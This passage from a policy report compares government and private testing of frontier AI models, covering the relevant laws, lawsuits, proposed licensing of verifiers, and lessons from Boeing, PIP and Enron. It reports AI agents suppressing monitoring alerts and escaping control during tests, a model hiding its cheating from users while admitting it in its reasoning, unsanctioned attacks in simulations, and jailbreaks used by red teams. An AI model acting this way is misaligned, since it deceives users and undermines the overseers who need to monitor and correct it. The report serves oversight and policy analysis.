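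New York's law may become stricter. The new office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers will pay for the office through a levy. Individuals cannot sue under the act, so if a company ignores an evaluator's warning, the evaluator can only tell the state, which may not act.

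### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

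The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the public, but does not cite SB 53. The older laws are broader and let the state challenge OpenAI's safety assurances as misleading and its testing as dangerous, without first showing that an event met SB 53's definition of an incident. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to make changes and give up profits from the alleged practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

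OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. The other companies' incidents support its claim that the problem is widespread, but they do less to rebut the charge that OpenAI misled the public, which depends on what OpenAI said and did. No court has ruled on either claim.

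Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, the three outsiders OpenAI invited to study the attack may have seen more of the evidence in six days than the state obtained by subpoena. Unlike invited investigators, however, the state can seek a court order requiring OpenAI to produce more.

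The suit could also discourage candour. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. A company whose disclosures are quoted against it may publish less or promise less about safety. The nuisance claim partly reduces this risk, because it concerns the danger to the public and would remain even if OpenAI had promised nothing.

Fifteen other states demanded answers from OpenAI after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. At least eight had already sued the company, but over harm from its chatbot.

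### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It is examining whether they used unfair or deceptive practices and will probably look at harm from rogue AI systems, according to *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* in The Indian Express. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, but the attack made it more urgent.

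The FTC planned to demand documents and testimony from executives. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*, citing Reuters, reports that the agency also planned to approach METR. A legal demand could obtain material that METR's contracts stop it from publishing. Private evaluation would then have a consequence that companies can't prevent by contract, though they might respond by showing evaluators less.

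FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejects the idea that an AI agent acts independently of the people who use it, and has suggested that companies should be liable for harm their products cause. His position would make it harder for a developer to blame a rogue model, but the FTC has not yet announced any findings, and it has no duty to investigate when an evaluator reports a danger.

### Whether evaluations without consequences do harm

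Some campaigners for stricter AI laws think private evaluators make matters worse. An evaluation can prevent harm only if somebody has to hold back a model that fails, and no American rule requires this. A company can also name respected testers in its system card and look more careful than it is. The campaigners object, too, that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. A drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it, whereas an AI company can release a model unless outsiders with a few days of access show that it is dangerous. The campaigners would rather the money and talent went into campaigning for binding rules.

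Defenders of evaluation reply that such rules need people who can carry them out. A legislature can more easily require a test if several organisations already know how to run it. Drug regulation in the United States grew in stages. In 1962, after a public disaster, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked, and it could give the job of checking to an existing regulator. If an AI disaster creates a similar demand for rules, today's evaluators will have methods and trained staff ready.

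The defenders have the better argument about skills. When the government wanted to restore Fable 5, it could call on CAISI's testers to check the new safeguards, and the FTC's reported interest in METR suggests that evaluators hold evidence enforcers want. But neither example shows that evaluation leads to binding rules. The campaigners are right that a reassuring report can help a company in the meantime.

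Evaluators can reduce that risk by stating before a test which result would make them advise against release, and by publishing afterwards what the company did. A clear warning also helps, but only if it reaches readers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol left out METR's warning about future models.

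## How government testing compares with private testing

A state can pass laws that give evaluations consequences, which a non-profit cannot do. But the two best-known government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, have no more power than METR to compel an AI company to give them access. The European Union's AI Office has more power, because it can demand access to a model and have a company fined for refusing.

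### The UK's AI Security Institute

UK AISI, which Rishi Sunak created as prime minister in November 2023, says it receives £66 million a year (about $88 million). It employs more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to public computing power worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Private groups can now raise money on a similar scale, as METR did this year, but METR has fewer than half as many people.

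UK AISI can't match the pay at AI companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, says that staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year. Many joined UK AISI instead of accepting packages worth millions.

Its access depends on voluntary agreements with the developers. In April it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

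Accounts differ on how much UK AISI learns about how companies develop their models. UK AISI says its collaborations give it "privileged access to their development approaches", while The Star reports that the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their top models. Both could be true if companies share their general methods but not the details. In that case, METR's team inside Anthropic, which has seen figures for each main stage of training, knows more about Anthropic than UK AISI does.

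In one red-teaming session in May, four of UK AISI's experts asked a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

UK AISI also studies subjects that a developer has little commercial reason to pay for. Its listed publications include work on whether chatbots mislead voters, whether models would sabotage safety research, and how well AI companies' internal monitors withstand attack. It gives away much of its testing software but shares a good deal of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

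The institute has no regulatory power. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether it would get any, and the government replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*. A year later the AI minister sounded firmer, promising in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) to legislate "wherever necessary". But when Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke about AI on 30 November, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation without announcing a duty to accept it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

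UK AISI has access to the prime minister that a private tester such as METR cannot count on. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. Before Prime Minister Burnham appeared at a parliamentary committee, the institute wrote to him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and may not be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he cited the letter to the committee, two days after speaking to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

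### CAISI

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that, as of May 2026, developers often provided CAISI with models that had reduced or removed safeguards, and that some of its evaluations covered models the public had never seen.

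CAISI's access to models resembles what OpenAI gave SecureBio and METR, but CAISI differs from them in two ways. Its agreements allow tests in classified environments, and it runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists from across the government who can take part in evaluations and comment on them. This helps evaluators judge whether a model's answer would bring somebody closer to a working weapon, because a biologist who knows only the published literature may not recognise a detail that a government has kept secret.

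UK AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer. The two offices have agreed to share research and testing, which has kept a little of CAISI's work public. In late July, well after the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments, UK AISI posted a joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The two offices found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cybersecurity. That finding would not embarrass any American developer, so its publication is weak evidence that CAISI could have published a critical report on one.

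### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024. The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train. They have to evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

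The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests.

A signatory can skip the external evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The shortage of evaluators could make the second exception important.

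The Act goes further than the code. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

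A developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, far more than California's $1 million per violation.

These powers are designed for investigations, not for routine testing before each release. The AI Office can evaluate a model when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The duties apply to models on the EU market, so it is less clear how far the powers cover models that a company uses only internally. National security remains the responsibility of member states, so the AI Office lacks the intelligence links that UK AISI and CAISI have. It also buys some outside expertise, including through a small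 contract with METR.

### What each kind of tester found

UK AISI gives rival models the same test and publishes the scores with the companies' names. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

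Ten attempts are too few to tell which of those two models is better. But the two results together showed that the ability was not limited to Anthropic's models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* draws the same conclusion from them. Neither company could have shown this as convincingly with a test of its own.

UK AISI uses the same approach to estimate how soon dangerous abilities will reach models that anyone can download. In its cybersecurity tests, recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI cautions that these results do not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability. A private group could also do this work, which requires only public models and a stable set of tests.

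#### GPT-5.6 Sol

UK AISI and METR both examined how GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves but formed different impressions. METR took some reassurance from how openly the model cheated. According to the trade news site Forkast, UK AISI found that the model often downplayed or omitted its cheating in the summaries it wrote for users, while calling it cheating in its private reasoning. Monitors that had access only to the model's actions were also much less reliable than monitors that had access to its reasoning.

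These findings are compatible. The misbehaviour was obvious to anyone who could read the model's reasoning, as METR could, but much harder for an ordinary user to notice. Still, someone who read only METR's report might have thought the model was more candid than it was.

The public and private evidence on hacking agreed. OpenAI had concluded before the launch that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target without human help. The model later failed every attempt at UK AISI's hardest test, which supported that conclusion.

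#### The Zero Energy test

That test was Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional research company. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to beat it. The private security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, helped review the design. Unlike UK AISI's earlier networks, this one had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in.

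UK AISI gave the models no login credentials and a single goal, to take control of the most sensitive part of the network. It published the results on 1 December. The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
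|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The conditions favoured the attacker. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team watched for intruders. It was small and had no cloud services, which most real companies use. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended. The result is therefore better evidence of what these models can do once they have a foothold than of whether they could get one.

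The test may understate the danger in other respects. UK AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. It plans a new version with one starting position outside the network and one inside.

Irregular, the private company whose faulty test environment had let Claude reach real systems, also tested GPT-6 Astra. It used real software and hardware instead of a simulated company. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success rates rose sharply from those of GPT-5.6 Sol:

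- from 14% to 63% on easy challenges
- from 15% to 30% on medium ones
- from 17% to 39% on hard ones

Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

Taken alone, Irregular's figures would suggest that GPT-6 Astra had improved greatly but still had a clear ceiling, while UK AISI's would suggest no ceiling. The tests measure different abilities, and OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber ability covers both. Under that definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened real systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Irregular's test bears mainly on the first ability and UK AISI's on the second. OpenAI had already said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, so UK AISI's government test supported the company's own warning.

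#### UK AISI and CAISI in the system cards

Transformer points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This fits the difference in the two institutes' money and staff. The omission doesn't prove that CAISI found nothing, because the companies write the cards, and CAISI may have shared findings that are classified or that it couldn't publish.

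UK AISI has also done well compared with private testers at breaking safeguards, on both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But this is probably due more to its staff than to its being a public body. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, and a well-funded private group could presumably hire someone like him.

In other areas the developers rely on private testers. Anthropic cites tests by METR to support its conclusion that Mythos 5 was still well below the company's human engineers at AI research.

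### Public and private testing side by side

| | UK AISI and CAISI | EU AI Office | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of models | Unreleased models that developers supply; any public model | Models on the EU market, when the Act's conditions for an evaluation apply | Unreleased models that developers supply; any public model |
| Access | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | Can demand it, including source code | Ranges from a few days with a model to METR's employee-like access at Anthropic |
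| Secret knowledge of weapons and cyber threats | Through security agencies and, at CAISI, classified testing | Little of its own | Only what a government chooses to share |
| Comparability across companies | High at UK AISI, which runs the same tests on rivals | Common legal duties, but developers arrange most tests | Good for public models; weaker for confidential work inside companies |
| Speed | Six days from announcement to findings for Mythos Preview; five months to build Zero Energy | Probably slow, because it works through formal requests | METR published on the day of GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release; its study at Anthropic took 11 weeks |
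| Staff | More than 100 technical staff at UK AISI; far fewer at CAISI | Can appoint outside experts | Fewer than 50 full-time at METR; most other groups are small |
| Publication | UK AISI publishes much and withholds some; CAISI stopped in June | Has to protect trade secrets | Subject to contracts and redaction |
| Power to compel | None | Access, corrective measures, withdrawal and fines | None |

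Neither government nor private testing is clearly faster. A private group can start as soon as it has signed a contract, and METR had its report on GPT-5.6 Sol ready for the first day of the limited release. UK AISI was nearly as quick with Mythos Preview, but by the time it published the Zero Energy results, the public could already use safeguarded versions of the Astra models. Building a good test takes months in either sector, and in 2026 models often improved in less time.

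Government authority matters less than it appears to for publicly comparing different companies' models. UK AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, as METR does, yet it openly ranks their models and they continue to supply them. This suggests that METR, which avoided such comparisons in its spring pilot, could risk publishing some, though a company may find it harder to fall out with a government than with a non-profit.

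### Weaknesses of public testing

Government testers who rely on voluntary access face the same practical limits as private testers. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request they tried. OpenAI then produced a fix, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking that it worked. With a legal right to the final version, the institute could have insisted on testing it.

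A government can also silence its own testers. OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions about one model, but the White House halted CAISI's assessments altogether. The British government has treated its institute better. Prime Minister Burnham asked it to publish its warning letter, though a successor could decide to keep the next one private.

Governments also have conflicts of interest. The October package that included UK AISI's new funding also aimed to "scale up home grown AI firms", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). In the United States, CAISI both tests companies and serves as their main point of contact in government. These conflicts are milder than being paid directly by the company under test, but officials who want investment from AI companies may not welcome a damaging report about one of them.

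A government with good test results may still act on them inconsistently. The second of two Forkast articles about GPT-5.6 notes that Washington withdrew Fable 5 over a jailbreak, then let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 broadly, although UK AISI's findings suggested that GPT-5.6's jailbreaks might be more severe. Officials may have had unpublished reasons, which outsiders could not check.

Government evaluators have some of the same personal ties to AI companies that critics object to at METR. UK AISI recruits from OpenAI and Google, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining, when the company was worth a small fraction of what it is now. A rule about owning shares is easier to apply than one about friendships, and private evaluators could adopt the same rule.

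Government testers can also cause accidents. In July, UK AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations. The institute has since changed the security of its tests, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet disconnected. It also did research prompted by the episode, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

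### What private testers already do, and what needs a government

Private groups already do most of the technical work. They measure dangerous abilities with safeguards switched off, attack those safeguards, review developers' own tests and investigate incidents. METR has gone further in studying how a company trains and uses its models than UK AISI appears to have. Governments rely on private expertise even for their own tests, as UK AISI did with SpecterOps. If the aim is only to find out what a model can do, and the developer cooperates, it matters little whether the tester works for a government.

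The difference between government and private testing matters much more when the developer does not cooperate. A private evaluator that a company turns away can publish a complaint and test the public version. The EU AI Office can order the company to hand over documents and give access to the model, and the Commission can fine the company for refusing. UK AISI and CAISI lack this power, but their legislatures could grant it. METR can't get it through contracts, because a contract binds only the companies that sign it.

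Classified information is a less absolute barrier to private testing, because a government can give private staff security clearance to work with it, as it does with defence contractors. But officials decide who gets clearance and can take it away. A biology tester without clearance can judge a model against published science, but not against what intelligence agencies know about an actual weapons programme.

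Only a public authority can order a company to withdraw a model, and it must act within the law. A private evaluator can at most advise against release. This division seems right even for people who trust METR more than the Commerce Department, because a company can challenge a government order in court and voters can replace the government that issued it.

Governments also have a duty to protect people who will never use the model. On the day UK AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He advised organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Haigh expects similar abilities to become freely available during 2027, because open models follow the leading ones by several months. Irregular or METR could have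 issued the same warning, and some security teams would have listened, but neither could order a review of every government department's cyber defences, as Burnham did that week after an attack on the work and pensions ministry.

Dealings between countries also need governments, because private groups can work across borders but cannot commit a state to share intelligence or accept common rules. Burnham has offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries and wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage their risks. Most of those experts could be private, but the governments that signed the agreement would have to give them the right to check.

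## Private evaluators licensed or supervised by government

Private evaluators now have to negotiate access with each company, but a law could give it to them. Under the main American proposals, private organisations would keep testing and auditing AI companies, while a government office would decide who qualifies, what they must examine and report, and when they lose their licence. The bills call these evaluators *independent verification organisations* (IVOs). No federal law of this kind exists yet. California has passed the first state rules for IVOs, but companies there do not have to hire one.

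### The bills in Congress

The idea reached Congress in June 2026 with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office says that CAISI would license the IVOs and that every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million would have to retain one. The IVO would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough, then report to CAISI. But the developer would not have to carry out the IVO's recommendations, according to Transformer.

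The draft would also have protected IVOs from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. This might have attracted evaluators that could not survive one large lawsuit, but it would have given them less reason to be careful.

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The rules on catastrophic risk went into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The bill's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains two separate checks:

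- **A yearly compliance audit.** A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years hires an outsider to check whether it kept to its own framework. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other.
- **An assessment by a licensed IVO.** For developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, the IVO judges whether the framework, governance and safeguards are adequate.

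"Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Under a literal reading of this definition, a model with a small chance of killing thousands of people could pass if its developer forecast large enough gains for medicine or the economy. The IVO would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and nobody has a reliable method for estimating either.

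To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan of its methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would revoke the licence if the IVO's methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This rule is clever because an evaluator that stayed silent to please its client would risk its licence. The July text leaves the question of when a fix becomes compulsory to later regulations.

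The bill covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it lets the Under Secretary raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the regulator would need a new law to cover those models.

Trahan revised the bill in November without Obernolte's formal support. The new version still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) that the July version would have barred states from imposing duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

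Two other proposals give the government more control. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which also relies on IVOs, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as METR's team works inside Anthropic now, to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the bills but criticise its timetable, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

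None of these bills has become law, and any that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the new majority as eager to act on AI but divided over which committees should handle it.

### California's rules for auditors

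Governor Gavin Newsom signed two auditing laws on 9 September. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate IVOs. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, provided that the payment does not depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO on grounds including conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

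The law expressly does not require companies to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. A company that does so gets some help in court, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. An early version would have helped much more, by having courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Dropping this presumption was probably wise, since a company that chose and paid its certifier could have bought a legal defence.

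AB 1405 is broader and less ambitious. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with California law must register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months, and they must keep their records for ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. CalMatters' *AB 1405* also reports a ban on negotiating for a job with the client during the audit. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both laws because separate state standards could fragment the rules while national and international ones are still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws.

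Illinois has gone further on one point. Tam, in *United States*, notes that it will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

California may follow. In November, a state report written with four outside experts recommended that the state set binding standards, license IVOs and require large developers to let them test models throughout development. The IVOs would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which would solve much of the problem with redactions. The report also asks the state to consider assigning evaluators itself. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

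| Proposal or law | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | Must the company act on findings? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | The developer hires an IVO that CAISI has licensed | No | Draft, since split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department licenses IVOs; the developer hires and may pay its yearly auditor | Later regulations would decide; the government could block a dangerous model | Revised in November, not passed |
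| SAFE AI Act | The government supplies the evaluators | Yes, models have to meet government standards | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company, if it wants an audit | No | Law; IVO criteria due by May 2027 |
| California's November report | The state might assign evaluators | Yes, under binding standards, with emergency shutdowns | Recommendations only |

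Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). If she is right, licensing alone adds little, because a licence can make a report more trustworthy but the company may still ignore it and release the model.

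### How much assurance an audit gives

A licence also means little unless people know how thorough the audit was. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI assurance levels*. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which aims to make audits of frontier developers normal.

At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. This is close to the best current practice. At the second level, which the paper sets as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors get more non-public information and examine the company as well as its models. The two highest levels are meant to remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. The fourth requires continuous verification, strong enough that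 rival countries could rely on it in a treaty. Nobody yet knows how to carry out the top two levels in full.

The scale would make the White House accord's promises easier to compare. SecureBio's four days with Astra and METR's 11-week study at Anthropic could both count as independent assessment, but they justify very different amounts of confidence. A regulator could also require a higher level as models become more dangerous. However, a level describes how thorough the audit was and how much access the auditors had. A dangerous model could receive a thorough audit, so readers still need the findings.

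The joint offering from AICPA and AIUC builds on SOC 2, the accounting profession's existing examination of controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Desai calls the combination promising but warns that better methods cannot guarantee credible results.

The offering's quarterly retesting suits AI better than a yearly audit, since a company may change its agents many times in a year. But the offering is mainly for businesses that want to know whether an agent is safe to buy. A bank could use it to help decide whether to trust a customer-service agent, but a government could not use it to learn whether a model in training had learned to deceive its developer, which is the kind of question Brundage's higher levels address.

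### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed aircraft makers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing paid the employees who did this for its aircraft, and the FAA supervised the programme. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

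The House transportation committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), documents several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to alert it to possible safety problems. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing did not share the finding with the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure.

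The FAA could also no longer tell when information had been left out. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. About 45 people in the FAA's Boeing office oversaw some 1,500 of the company's delegated staff. According to the House committee, FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists' objections at Boeing's request.

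Congress changed the rules in December 2020. The FAA now approves the individuals who act on its behalf, manufacturers have to disclose information about safety-critical systems, and anyone who interferes with a delegated employee risks a penalty. In 2024 an expert panel that the law created found that Boeing's reorganised programme still left opportunities for retaliation.

IVOs would be more independent than Boeing's delegated staff, because the developer would not employ them. The FAA's part in the case applies more directly to AI. Despite decades of experience with aircraft, the agency lost track of one system after delegating most of the work. An AI regulator that delegates from the start may never develop comparable expertise.

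### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. European law left certification to private companies called *notified bodies*, which national governments approved and supervised. Each manufacturer chose and paid its own notified body, and PIP used the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

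TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times in ten years and announced every visit in advance, according to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). The firm never had the implants tested, and it never inspected PIP's business records, which could have revealed how little medical silicone PIP was buying. But the court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. It had to take such steps only if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the rules.

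The case shows that a supervised private inspector can follow the rules and still miss a fraud. The rules assumed an honest manufacturer, as the first of Brundage's assurance levels largely does. An AI company could similarly give its evaluator an unrepresentative checkpoint or leave an embarrassing training run out of the records. An embedded evaluator who is free to look around is harder to fool than one who visits by appointment. This is another reason to prefer METR's terms at Anthropic to a fixed list of documents.

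The EU tightened supervision in stages. Under its 2017 regulation on medical devices, notified bodies have to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and test samples. Experts from the European Commission and other member states join the national authority in assessing each notified body. Fewer notified bodies qualified under the new rules, and manufacturers had to queue for certificates. In 2023 the EU postponed some deadlines to as late as 2028 to avoid shortages of devices.

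French courts also allowed some victims to seek compensation from TÜV Rheinland, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found the firm negligent. The immunity in the Great American AI Act draft would probably have denied people harmed by an AI model a similar claim against a careless IVO. A cap on damages or compulsory insurance would protect small evaluators without removing all their liability.

### Company audits after Enron

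American accounting firms largely supervised one another until Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed amid fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects samples of their work and can punish them. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund it, so it does not depend on an annual vote in Congress.

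Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now chooses them instead of the managers who prepare the accounts. The law also bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the same client. A similar rule for AI would probably have disqualified Accenture as Anthropic's evaluator.

Some of the best evidence on the inspections comes from foreign companies listed in the United States, because several countries refused to let American inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Countries that refused access may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but it suggests that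 supervision can improve private audits even when the client still pays.

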